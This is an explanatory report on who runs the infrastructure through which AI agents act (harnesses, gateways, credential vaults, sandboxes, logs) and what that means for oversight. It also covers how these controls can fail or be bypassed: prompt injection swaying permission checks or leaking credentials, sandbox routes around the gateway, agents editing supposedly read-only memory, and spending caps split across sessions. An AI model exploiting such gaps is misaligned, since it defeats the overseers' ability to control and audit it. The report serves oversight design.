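# Who will control the systems through which AI agents act, and what that means for oversight

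## How an agent's action reaches the world, and who can stand in between

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as sending an email, editing a file, booking a flight or paying a supplier. The model itself produces only text, so other software has to run the commands, supply the passwords, check permissions and record the results. This software, between the agent's decision and its effect, is the action layer.

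Model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, large cloud providers and some smaller independent companies all sell versions of the action layer. Who will run most of it matters for oversight, because the operator can watch an agent's actions as they happen and can often stop them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agent safety to road safety. Driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights and speed cameras work on every driver, however well trained. Much research on agent safety tries to change the agent itself, as driver training does, and the paper argues that agents will also need external systems like traffic lights.

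Agents reach outside software through tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something, such as look up an order or issue a refund. Developers used to write a separate connection for every service. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to remove that need (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). MCP is an open standard by which agents discover and call tools. The AAIF, a foundation, now hosts the standard. A service such as a payments company runs an MCP server, which lists its tools and the inputs each one needs. The application that runs the agent contains an MCP client, which fetches the list and sends the calls.

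### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a pair of headphones arrived broken, and the shop's support agent decides to refund the 180 dollars. The shop takes its payments through Stripe, a payments company. Between the decision and the customer's bank statement, the refund passes through these hands:

| Step | In and out | Possible operators | What the operator can see | What it can block or undo |
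|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools go in; a tool call comes out | Model developer, a cloud hosting the model, the shop itself | Everything in the prompt | Can make the model refuse; there is nothing to undo yet |
| Harness | The tool call goes in; the harness passes it on and returns the result | Shop, model developer, cloud, independent firm | Every model turn, call and result | Can drop the call or stop the agent |
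| Permission check | The call and the user's identity go in; "allow", "deny" or "ask" comes out | Shop, model developer, cloud, independent firm, identity company | Tool, amount and user; sometimes the earlier conversation | Can block the call, cannot reverse it |
| Credential | A call without a password goes in; a call with one comes out | Shop, model developer, sandbox firm, independent firm | Which account the agent used, and when | Can withhold or withdraw access |
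| Sandbox or tool server | A command or call goes in; a request to Stripe comes out | Shop, model developer, cloud, sandbox firm, Stripe | Commands, files and network traffic, or the call alone | Can cut the connection; can restore files, not money |
| Destination service | The request goes in; a refund record comes out | Stripe | Account, charge, amount, credential | Can refuse, demand approval, sometimes cancel |
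| Payment | A refund instruction goes in; a credit to the customer comes out | Card network, customer's bank | Amount and original transaction | Can reject the refund |
| Log | Events go in; a record comes out | Every operator above, each for its own part | Its own part | Can supply evidence for a later correction |

First, the model produces a short text that names a refund tool, an order number and the amount. No money has moved yet. Next, the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, passes the call on and returns the result to the model. Developers originally wrote this loop themselves. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes how the company came to sell it as a hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, built around its Claude models. Whoever runs the loop sees more than anyone else on the path, since the customer's complaint, the calls and the results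 all go through it.

The designs differ most in how they handle permission. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway, a checkpoint that tool calls pass through. AWS's *Policy Overview* uses a similar refund as an example. The gateway combines the tool call with the identity of the user behind the agent and tests both against written rules. One rule lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds below $500. A call goes through only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. A $180 refund therefore passes and a $600 refund does not, regardless of the model's reasoning, because the check runs outside the agent's code.

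Such a rule is exact, but people can still write it incorrectly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but the accompanying code permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. Confusing units can cause a bigger error. Stripe's programming interface takes amounts in cents, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. If the shop's refund tool also took amounts in cents, the same rule would block the $180 refund (18,000 cents) and every other refund of $5 or more. An auditor therefore has to test the rule against the tool, not just read the policy.

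Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes a check that relies on judgement. A shop can let a tool run freely, require a person's approval every time, or choose "auto". Under "auto", Anthropic's server considers the tool, the input, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for. It then runs the call, pauses it for approval or denies it, and the shop cannot override a denial. This check uses far more context than AWS's rule does, which also gives outsiders more ways to influence it. Text that the shop submits as a user message counts as the user's intent, so a shop that submits a customer's complaint this way lets the customer argue for the refund. Anthropic advises requiring human approval for tools exposed to this risk. The policies also don't cover custom tools that run in the shop's own application.

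Both kinds of check depend on knowing what a call will do, which the tool's name may not reveal. The July 2026 version of the standard puts the tool's name in the outer header of each request, so that a gateway can decide without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documentation describes a general tool, `stripe_api_write`, that issues refunds, creates coupons and updates customer records. A gateway that reads only the name cannot distinguish these actions. It must also read the contents, unless the service copies the relevant detail into a header, as the Model Context Protocol specification allows.

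An approval step that depends on a tool's name can stop working when the available tools change. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* presents a working refund agent built on software from Portia AI, an independent firm. The agent reads the customer's email, compares it with a written refund policy, and pauses for a person's approval whenever it is about to call a tool named `create_refund`. Stripe's current list has no tool with that name, so a shop that kept the old check unchanged would have an approval step that never runs.

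Stripe will not act on a request without proof that the shop authorised it. The proof is either an API key, which is a long secret string, or a token issued through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access without sharing a password. If the key or token is stored beside the agent's code, an attacker may get the agent to leak it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page. To prevent this, Anthropic keeps tokens in a separate vault, and a relay fetches one only when a request needs it. Shops that host their own sandbox can run such a relay themselves, according to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*. Whoever holds the credential can stop a refund by withholding the token, without needing to understand the refund, but this also stops everything else the agent does on the account.

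From here the refund can take two routes. Over MCP, the call goes to Stripe's own tool server. Alternatively, the agent writes a command that contacts Stripe directly, and the command runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The sandbox's operator can inspect the command and close the network connection. The direct route bypasses any gateway unless someone has configured the sandbox so that the gateway is the only way out. AWS promises to intercept every action that passes through its gateway, but not actions that go around it.

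Stripe then applies its own controls, whoever built the agent. When an agent acts with a user's credentials, Stripe says it can require that user to approve the refund in its dashboard, and the request lapses after 24 hours without approval. This is separate from any approval in the harness, so it can catch a refund that the harness let through. The Portia example connects with an API key instead, so a shop with that set-up cannot count on Stripe's approval step to make up for the outdated check. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* also describes a unique label on each request, which keeps the customer from being refunded twice, for a total of 360 dollars, if the connection breaks and the harness sends the request again.

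The payment rules limit the damage further. A refund can go only to the payment method the customer used, and total refunds cannot exceed the original charge. A hijacked agent could therefore harm the shop by refunding past customers, but it could not use this tool to send money to a stranger's account. Undoing a refund is harder than making it. Stripe lets the shop cancel some card refunds for a short period, but only by hand in the dashboard, so an agent that can create a card refund through the programming interface cannot cancel it there. The customer sees the credit roughly five to ten business days later. If the bank cannot process the refund, the money can take up to 30 days to return to the shop's Stripe balance.

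By then several partial records exist. The harness has the conversation and the calls, the gateway has its decision, and Stripe has the tool call and the refund. Many card refunds also have a reference number that the customer's bank can use to trace the credit. An investigator needs the harness's record to find out why the agent paid, and Stripe's or the bank's to find out whether the money arrived. Some records are also better protected than others from the company under investigation. Anthropic keeps the full history of a hosted session on its own servers, but the company using the agent can delete it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*.

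### What oversight needs from these systems

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world. They identify three functions for this infrastructure.

Attribution ties an action to someone who can answer for it. The paper proposes linking agents to legal persons, issuing certificates that make checkable claims about an agent (such as which tools it can use), and giving identifiers to individual running agents. The refund can already be partly attributed, since Stripe's token points to an account at the shop. But the token works only at Stripe, so it cannot connect the refund with what the same agent did in the shop's mailbox a minute earlier. Chan and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for building identifiers that follow an agent from one service to the next.

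A second function is shaping the agent's interactions. Chan and colleagues include separate channels for agent traffic, protocols by which agents communicate, and devices that hold agents to their commitments. They also include oversight layers, which are the most relevant to the refund. An oversight layer combines a monitor that detects when someone should intervene with a means of intervening. Stripe's approval page is one, and its weakness is that people stop reading warnings that come too often. Chan and colleagues also doubt that the market will supply enough oversight layers. For example, an AI company that earns money from agents' purchases may be slow to offer users a way to limit those purchases.

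The remaining function is response, which means detecting harm and putting it right. It covers systems for reporting incidents and reversing an agent's actions. Although the refund example doesn't show it, making mistakes easy to undo gives developers and users less reason to prevent them. Chan and colleagues suggest addressing this as insurers do, with premiums and deductibles.

These functions will probably arrive at different times. An approval step or a reversal mechanism helps the first company that installs it, but an identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it. This is consistent with the products along the refund's path, which are mostly permission checks, vaults and logs.

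### Five jobs, often in different hands

Chan and colleagues' definition excludes what an agent needs just to operate, such as computing power and memory. The action layer is broader because it includes the loop and the sandbox. It consists of five jobs: running the loop, executing commands, holding credentials, granting permission and keeping records. One company can do all five, or several can divide them.

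Different companies can run different parts of Anthropic's own agent product. Customers can run commands on their own machines or with the sandbox firms Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel, while Anthropic keeps running the loop, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Rogo, which makes AI software for institutional finance, is building an analyst agent this way with Vercel. Anthropic runs the loop and keeps the state of the session, while Vercel can run the commands and add the credentials as requests leave the sandbox. E2B, another sandbox firm, offers the same split, according to its *Claude Managed Agents* documentation. Yet another party can control permissions. MCP servers can now connect to company identity systems such as Microsoft's Entra or Okta, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, so the department that decides which employees may open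 the accounts can also decide which agents may.

For a company like Rogo, the question of who controls the action layer therefore has to be answered separately for each job. Some jobs matter more for oversight than others. Moving the sandbox from Anthropic to Vercel changes who could cut the agent's network connection, but the record of the agent's calls stays where it was. Moving the loop would change who can reconstruct what happened.

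### Three outcomes, and how to tell them apart

The market could settle in three broad ways. Model developers could run most of the action layer and sell it with their models. Cloud providers could run it as a service for companies that already rent their computers. Or the work could spread across independent brokers, which connect agents to services but sell neither a leading model nor large-scale cloud computing. Portia is a small independent broker. Stripe, by contrast, is a destination service, where the action takes effect, and it keeps its powers over refunds in all three cases.

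Google, Amazon and Microsoft are hard to classify because each develops models and runs a large cloud. A workable rule is to classify each case by what the customer must buy to get the action layer. If the customer must use the company's model, the case counts for the model developers. If the customer must have an account on the company's cloud but can bring another firm's model, it counts for the cloud providers. If the customer needs neither, it counts for the independent brokers.

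A product's group depends on which model or cloud it requires, not on who sells it. Claude Managed Agents is available through both AWS and Google Cloud, but it runs only Claude, so it belongs with the model developers even when Amazon sells it. AWS's gateway belongs with the cloud providers even if the agent behind it uses Claude. Some products will require both a particular model and a particular cloud. These count under the model developers, because a tie to one model leaves the customer less choice than a tie to a cloud that offers many. That convention is somewhat arbitrary, and it matters most for Google. A company that writes its own harness and manages its own keys doesn't buy the action layer from anyone, so it falls outside all three groups.

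The rule depends on bundling, which means selling the action layer together with another product, such as a model or cloud computing. Bundling can be convenient for a small business, which gets a loop, a vault and a log without hiring anyone to build them. It can also keep rivals out if customers cannot get the parts separately.

A company can limit that power by multi-homing, which means using several competing providers at once so that no single one controls its access. MCP makes this fairly easy where agents connect to services. Stripe's server, for example, has the same address for Claude, ChatGPT and the coding tools Cursor and VS Code. The shop could run its support agent with one provider and its bookkeeping agent with another, and both could reach the same Stripe account.

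Switching costs, meaning the money, time and risk involved in changing providers, work in the other direction. A shop that left AWS's gateway would have to rewrite and retest its permission rules. One that left Anthropic's vault would have to authorise its agents again at every service. The harness may also need work, because developers tune it to a particular model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as it neared the limit of the text it could handle, so the company added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed. A harness built for Claude will probably need at least as much adjustment for a competitor's model. MCP removes only the work of reconnecting the tools. Chan and colleagues warn that dominant companies can gain from keeping the other parts incompatible, much as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp reviews to Google.

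Oversight leverage is how much a regulator or auditor can learn about agents' behaviour, and how much they can change it, by acting on a given operator. In the case of the 180-dollar refund, an order to Stripe to require human approval would apply to every agent that issues refunds through Stripe, whatever model or harness it used, but not to refunds through other payment companies. An order to Anthropic to keep session logs for a year would cover refunds, emails and deleted files, but only for agents that run on Anthropic's service.

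## Action services run by the model developers

Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents in April 2026 so that companies would not have to build their own loop, sandbox, credential vault and log. It charges its usual price for the model's text plus $0.08 for each hour a session is actively running. An agent running continuously for 30 days would incur $57.60 in hourly charges. Early customers included Notion, which makes software for shared documents, the Japanese retailer Rakuten, and Asana, which makes project-management software. The announcement gives no figures for sessions or revenue, so the customer list is better evidence of interest in the service than of how much it is used.

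### How the hosted service works

Suppose a software company wants an agent to repair its failed builds (a build is the automated process that turns source code into a working program). The company first defines an "agent", which in this service is a saved configuration of a model, a prompt, a set of tools and the limits on their use. It then defines an "environment", the place where commands run, with its network rules and installed software. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic suggests allowing this kind of agent to connect only to the host that stores the code and the registry that supplies software packages. Each failed build then starts a "session", a single run of that agent in that environment, with its own sandbox. Since many sessions can share one configuration, a single change can affect all later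 runs, whether it tightens a rule or introduces a careless mistake.

Anthropic first kept the log, the harness and the sandbox together in one container, a sealed package of software. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post the company published in April 2026, explains why it abandoned this design. When a container failed, the session was lost. Engineers could find the cause only by opening a command line inside the container, but it often held customers' data, so they effectively couldn't debug it. Anthropic therefore moved the log outside the container. The harness now adds every model call, tool call and result to the log without overwriting earlier entries. If the harness crashes halfway through a repair, a replacement reads the log and resumes from the last event.

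This design helps auditors because the service needs the log to recover from crashes, so the record exists whether or not the customer turned on logging. But the log may not show exactly what text the model received. A long session can exceed the amount of text the model can handle, so the harness may summarise or drop older events before the next model call. To explain a bad decision, an investigator may need to know what the harness left out.

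The vault keeps passwords from both the harness and the sandbox. Anthropic argues that a simpler remedy, giving the agent a token with narrow permissions, relies on guessing what a model could do with limited access, and that the guess gets riskier as models improve. Pogorelec points out that the vault covers only MCP tools and "supported API calls", so a customer should check any other service before the agent goes live.

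Anthropic also adjusts the harness for each new Claude model, as it did with the resets for Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, summarising, running tools and caching (reusing text the model has already processed) work differently on Claude than on other models. When a new model comes out, a customer can edit the agent's configuration and rerun its own tests without rebuilding anything. The agent may then behave differently under the same instructions, so an audit of the old model and harness may not apply to the new ones.

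### What Anthropic sees once customers run the commands

In May 2026, Anthropic added an option to run an agent's commands outside Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how this works. Anthropic puts the build-repair agent's session in a queue. A small program on the company's machine, called a worker, claims the session and downloads the agent's saved instructions and memory. Claude, which still runs on Anthropic's servers, issues a command, such as running the test that failed. The worker runs the command and sends back the output. This repeats until the agent finishes.

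Anthropic therefore still receives every command and every result. If the agent opens a file of customer records to trace the fault, its contents go to Anthropic, while files the agent never opens stay where they are. Anthropic keeps the transcript, as it does for fully hosted sessions, and also stores the agent's long-term memory with all earlier versions. Because Anthropic runs the loop, it can stop an agent between commands, but it cannot stop a command already running on the customer's machine.

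Anthropic's *Security model* lists what Anthropic gave up: it does not inspect the software in the customer's sandbox, cannot detect tampering with it, and cannot enforce the deletion of data that has reached the sandbox. The customer's firewall determines which outside computers a command can contact. A malicious package in the build could copy the customer's source code to a stranger's server while printing "all tests passed", and Anthropic's log would show an ordinary command with an ordinary result. Only the customer or its sandbox provider would have evidence of the transfer. E2B, for example, notes that the sandbox holds the runtime logs and the network access.

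A restriction that Anthropic enforces on its own servers can also be weaker inside the customer's sandbox. If a customer marks an agent's memory as read-only, Anthropic rejects any change the agent tries to save. But the agent works from a local copy, which its commands can alter, and later steps in the same session may read the altered version. Anthropic advises customers who cannot accept this to disable the command line for that agent.

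In the same release Anthropic introduced MCP tunnels, which let Claude reach tool servers inside a company's private network. A small gateway on the company's side makes one encrypted outgoing connection, so the company does not have to open its network to incoming traffic. The tunnel protects the connection, but the tools' results still go to Anthropic because Claude has to process them.

Some customers wanted to keep more in house. On 12 November 2026 Anthropic began offering the whole service as software that customers run themselves, according to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026). It is a private beta, a test version that customers must ask to join. The three arrangements divide the work as follows:

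| | Hosted (April) | Customer's sandbox (May) | Self-hosted (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Commands | Anthropic | Customer or sandbox firm | Customer |
| Session log | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Credentials | Anthropic | Anthropic; a sandbox firm can add some | Customer |
| Network limits | Anthropic applies the customer's list | Customer's firewall | Customer |
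| Model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or a large cloud |

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs in the self-hosted version. But the model still runs elsewhere, and each call to it sends the conversation so far, including the files the agent has read and the output of its commands. Vonk (2026) likewise points out in *Self-hosted Managed Agents* that the customer's list of permitted hosts limits where the agent can connect but not what is sent to the model.

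Anthropic's remaining powers depend on where the customer sends those calls. If they go straight to Anthropic, each one carries session, agent and environment identifiers that the customer cannot turn off. The identifiers contain no names or content, but Anthropic can use them to tell which agent made which calls. Anthropic's safety filters can also block a request. By default, another Claude model chosen by Anthropic, possibly a weaker one, may then answer. The customer can switch this substitution off, but if it stays on, they find out about a substitution only by reading the session record.

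If the customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud instead, the server sends no identifiers and does not connect to Anthropic. An order to Anthropic would probably reveal very little about that agent. The product still counts as one of the model developers' products, but for oversight the customer is now the operator and decides how long to keep the log.

Anthropic may have kept one contractual power over customers who self-host. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report in The New Stack, a technology publication, that these customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. If the report is correct, Anthropic can demand a quick response even where it cannot see the agent, but it would still depend on the customer to act.

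### Personal agents and the accounts people connect to them

Developers control much more of the system when they offer personal agents. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September 2026 as agents that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a user gives the dot a goal, connects the applications it needs and sets what it may do without asking. OpenAI supplies the model, GPT-6 Astra, and a cloud computer for each dot, and the user grants access through OpenAI's app.

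OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers on its more expensive Pro and Business Premium plans, excluding Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. On 2 December it opened Dots to people who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user has connected. It also works with Slack and Microsoft Teams, two office messaging services (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*). Some users can text their dot through Linq, an outside messaging company, so another company can hold part of the record even when one developer runs the service.

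ChatGPT itself connects to many of the same accounts through plugins. How much harm a mistake can do depends on the access each connection gives. Users of Apple's iCloud can let ChatGPT read their mail and update their calendar, so a mistake could cancel a meeting. For bank accounts, OpenAI works with Plaid, a company that links applications to financial institutions. Plaid's connections cover more than 12,000 institutions, and ChatGPT can read balances and transactions but cannot move money, Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI started this feature in May with Pro subscribers and extended it to free users in the United States in October.

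Connected applications can now also start ChatGPT on a task. For example, a user can ask ChatGPT to watch a channel and prepare a summary whenever new information appears there. The application notifies ChatGPT over MCP, and no one has to type a request at that moment. A message from another person can therefore start the agent. If that message contains hidden instructions, the user may not be watching when the agent reads them.

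OpenAI also offers workspace agents for offices. They run in its cloud and keep working after the user goes offline. They can move a task between several tools and ask for approval along the way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. OpenAI reportedly planned to combine its agents, coding tools and outside services in one ChatGPT application, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. A person who used all of these would rely on one company for most of what their agents do.

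Dots competes with Muse, a personal agent from Meta, according to Capelouto. Parvez (2026) found in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both can access emails, logins and calendars.

### What outside harnesses may use

An outside company can build its own harness and buy access to the models it runs. Anthropic sells direct access to Claude for customers who want to write their own agent loop. It also offers the Claude Agent SDK, a kit based on the harness of its coding tool, Claude Code.

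OpenAI controls outside use of its subscriptions more tightly. Some ChatGPT subscribers can let applications in a limited preview draw on the usage included in their monthly plan, and they can cap how much each application uses. Other applications need an API key, and someone has to pay for that usage separately. A small firm with a good harness could therefore look expensive next to Dots, because its users would pay for the model twice. In October OpenAI began giving eligible Pro and Business subscribers promotional API credits, which narrow the difference while they last.

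People can use their ChatGPT account to log in to participating products, which receive their name, email address and profile picture. Logging in does not share conversations or memory, or let the product use the subscriber's model allowance. OpenAI can thus become the sign-in provider for other companies' products while keeping the model allowance under separate terms.

### Why developers might keep this business, and why they might lose it

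A developer can tune a model and a harness together. In Anthropic's internal tests on producing structured files, Managed Agents raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The improvement is substantial, but a standard loop is a weak baseline, because a specialist firm would not sell one. The tests do not show how Managed Agents would compare with a harness that such a firm had tuned for Claude.

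The history of the resets supports both sides. Anthropic was well placed to notice Sonnet 4.5's tendency to rush, but the correction was useless a generation later. If new models keep having new quirks, the developer will usually learn about them first. But if models come to need less help, an independent harness will lose less by being slightly out of date. Anthropic itself reports that single-task harnesses do very well in narrow fields, so the developer's tuning advantage is probably greatest for general-purpose agents at companies with few engineers.

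Some of the service's other gains depend little on owning the model. Separating the harness from the sandbox let Claude start answering before a container was ready, which cut the typical wait for the first text by about 60% and the longest waits by more than 90%. An independent firm could adopt the same design.

Being available by default is a stronger advantage, especially with consumers. Someone who already uses ChatGPT can create a dot there without looking for a separate company to hold passwords or run commands. Anthropic also gives all customers of its programming interface access to Managed Agents by default. Large organisations are harder to win this way. OpenAI leaves Dots off by default in its Enterprise plan, so someone in the organisation has to turn them on.

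Accumulated data makes these services harder to leave. A dot reached by text message uses the same memory and plugins as the one in the ChatGPT app, so its user has a reason to stay with OpenAI on every device. Managed Agents can review past sessions on a schedule, look for patterns and update an agent's memory, a process that Anthropic calls "dreaming". The longer a company uses the service, the more it would have to rebuild elsewhere. Cornelißen notes that even customers who move to Anthropic's own self-hosted version cannot transfer their existing agents and sessions and must set everything up again.

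Companies that use several models have the clearest reason to look beyond the developers' own action services. A firm might prefer Claude for programming and a cheaper model for sorting email. If it bought each developer's action layer, it would have to manage separate logs, permission rules and credentials. Sentry, which makes software for finding bugs, has combined its own debugging agent, which finds the cause of a fault, with a Claude agent that writes the correction. Customers like Sentry use the developer's service for one part of a longer process and still need something to connect the parts.

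Customers' need to keep data in house has already changed what developers sell. Anthropic's zero-retention agreements, under which it does not keep customers' requests, do not cover its hosted service, and neither do its agreements under HIPAA, the US law on health data. In seven months Anthropic went from running everything to offering software that customers can run almost entirely themselves, which suggests it was not confident that they would accept full hosting. OpenAI also faced demand for more local control and in April added local execution to its kit for building agents, according to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*.

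Few customers may choose to self-host, however. Those who do must secure the server, install updates and watch for unusual use, and they lose scheduled runs and several other features of the hosted version. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* "strongly" recommends the hosted service to most enterprises. Self-hosting will probably appeal most to large or heavily regulated organisations. They may also run some of the agents that regulators care about most, so a small share of customers could account for a larger share of the risk.

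The hourly fee is a weak reason to leave. At $0.08 an hour, running an agent nonstop for a year would cost about $700, excluding the model, which is less than many companies would spend on a few days of an engineer's time. The model usually costs more, and a harness that works with only one developer's models prevents a company from moving a task to another developer's cheaper model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that every enterprise was now thinking about what it spends on AI and what it gets in return. He was promoting GPT-5.6 Sol, which he said was 54% more token-efficient at coding tasks, meaning that it needs less text to do the same work.

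Developers are therefore likely to keep control of most personal agents, which combine the app, the memory and the connected accounts in one product. Business customers have more reason to separate the model from the software around it, and many already rent computers from a company that offers models from several developers.

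## Action services run by the cloud providers

Amazon sells Bedrock AgentCore to businesses of this kind. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* describes AgentCore as a set of services for building and running agents with any model and any harness. AgentCore includes the gateway from the refund example. Amazon (2026) describes Bedrock, the wider product, as a single service offering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Cohere and Amazon itself. Hinchcliffe (2026) argues in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* that AWS now wants to govern agents' work as well as supply the computers they run on.

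### What AWS puts around an agent

When a company's finance agent looks up an invoice or pays a supplier, AgentCore's gateway identifies who is behind the call in one of two ways. If the user logged in through OAuth, the company's rules can refer to details such as the user's role. If the caller has an account in IAM, AWS's existing permission system, the rules can refer to the account's name but not to a role label, according to AWS's documentation. A company that already manages its staff and software in IAM can therefore govern agents without building a second directory, but its rules can use less detail about the caller.

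AgentCore also has a vault for credentials. A sample coding agent that AWS published gets its access to GitHub, a site for storing code, from this vault and never holds a long-lived password. VentureBeat reported that AgentCore also came with 13 ready-made evaluators to measure the quality of an agent's work and could alert developers when that quality fell.

According to *AWS re:Invent* (Faisal, 2026), AWS announced spending caps for Bedrock in December 2026. The caps apply to the cost of running agents, so the company needs a separate rule at the gateway to limit what the finance agent pays suppliers.

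The gateway's logs are less complete by default than the session log in Anthropic's service. AWS publishes summary measurements automatically but records the details of individual requests only after the customer turns on tracing, so an auditor investigating an incident may not have those details.

### Rules that take account of earlier calls

AWS's original gateway rules evaluate each call separately, so a limit of $500 per refund does not stop an agent from issuing forty refunds of $499, nearly $20,000 in total. In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language for rules that also depend on what the agent has already done. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* allows an agent to sell shares only if it obtained approval within the previous hour for the same stock and the same number of shares.

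People can easily get such rules wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) recounts AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers, which could be written as either of two rules that differ by one word. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it allows all three, $1,000 over the cap, because none has completed yet. If it adds up requested transfers, it blocks the third.

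The cap also applies only within a session, and the application calling the gateway decides when a new session begins, so an agent could move $100,000 over twenty sessions under a $5,000 cap. Changing one of these rules ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history, so a company that tightens its cap at midday also resets the running total. The rules can look back at most 24 hours, and they work only if the gateway and the tools behind it are in the same AWS account and region.

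InfoQ reported that when Dogwood came out, AWS's tools for mathematically analysing rules could not handle rules about sequences of actions. So a company had to choose between limits on an agent's whole course of action and limits it could formally check. AWS's next product appears to remove much of the need to choose.

### Greenlight, step by step

AWS launched Greenlight in preview on 1 December 2026. It uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to work out whether a statement follows from a set of rules and assumptions. AWS has long used the technique on its own systems, for example to check whether a customer's stored files can be reached from the internet by any route. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, summarised the aim for agents: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions" (quoted in Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*).

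*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. A developer types "govern my agent" in Claude Code, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or Kiro (Amazon's coding tool). The team decides which connections to allow and selects the material, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, from which a language model will draft rules. For the finance agent, one rule might forbid paying a supplier within 24 hours of a change to the supplier's bank details unless a manager has approved the change.

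Greenlight then translates the rule into a logical statement: for every possible payment, either the bank details have not changed in the past 24 hours, or the record contains a manager's approval. AWS has described a similar translation for AgentCore's earlier rules. Software builds a list of valid tools and inputs from the tools' descriptions, then checks each drafted rule against the list. Such a check could catch the fault in the old Portia example, where the approval step depended on a tool name that Stripe no longer used.

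Greenlight then searches the possible orders of tool calls for violations. For example, the finance agent may have one permission to update supplier records and another to pay invoices. Each is reasonable alone, but an agent with both could change a supplier's account number and then send money to the new account. A successful proof covers every possible sequence of calls, including those no one thought to test.

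Before accepting a rule, the team can see which past calls the rule would have blocked. Greenlight then installs the approved rules at AgentCore's gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, where the agent cannot change them. The agent can then use only the tools and contact only the network addresses that the company has approved. Greenlight can later propose changes based on the agent's recent activity, but a person has to approve them.

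In Strands Box, the limit on network addresses could also stop an agent from going around the gateway.

### The arithmetic behind the sales argument

Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, argued for Greenlight by saying that an agent that errs in 0.1% of its steps has only "about a 35%" chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The exact figure is 36.8%, which is the 0.999 chance of one correct step raised to the power of 1,000. Over 100 steps, the chance is about 90%. To reach 99% over 1,000 steps, the error rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

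The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Neither assumption is quite true. If errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, more of the other tasks will be free of errors. Agents also often notice when a command fails and try again.

Greenlight also addresses only some errors. Suppose nine in ten of the agent's errors break a written rule and the gateway blocks them all. The rate of errors that get through falls to 0.01% per step, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one rises to about 90%. The remaining errors are actions the rules permit, such as paying the wrong invoice for a plausible amount. Greenlight can make long tasks much safer without raising their success rate as much, because blocking a wrong payment does not make the right one.

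The usual alternative to a rule at the gateway is to have a person approve each important step, but Wheatley (2026) points out in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that this leaves agents waiting. A rule is most useful where it replaces approvals that people were giving without much thought.

### What a proof leaves open

An AWS director told the trade publication CRN that Greenlight gives "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent" (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). That can be true of a formal rule applied to calls that reach the gateway, but the company may have written the wrong rule. For example, if the rule covers only changes to existing suppliers, the finance agent could create a second supplier with the same name and a different bank account. The money would then go to the wrong account even though the proof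 still holds.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point about software in *The proof is in the spec*. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make.

Greenlight's preview of past calls helps catch one kind of unit error. If a team applies a limit written in dollars to a tool that counts in cents, almost every past refund will appear as blocked, and the team will notice. The opposite mistake is harder to see. A limit of 50,000, written for cents, would allow refunds of almost $50,000 from a tool that counts in dollars, but the rule would look fine because no past refund would appear as blocked.

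CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) reports several further limits that analyst Frank Dickson found in AWS's documentation. Greenlight's analysis assumes that tools report their actions accurately, so its proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". Greenlight cannot identify managers unless a rule or a tool call supplies that information. A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling. The analysis reaches no conclusion on some questions.

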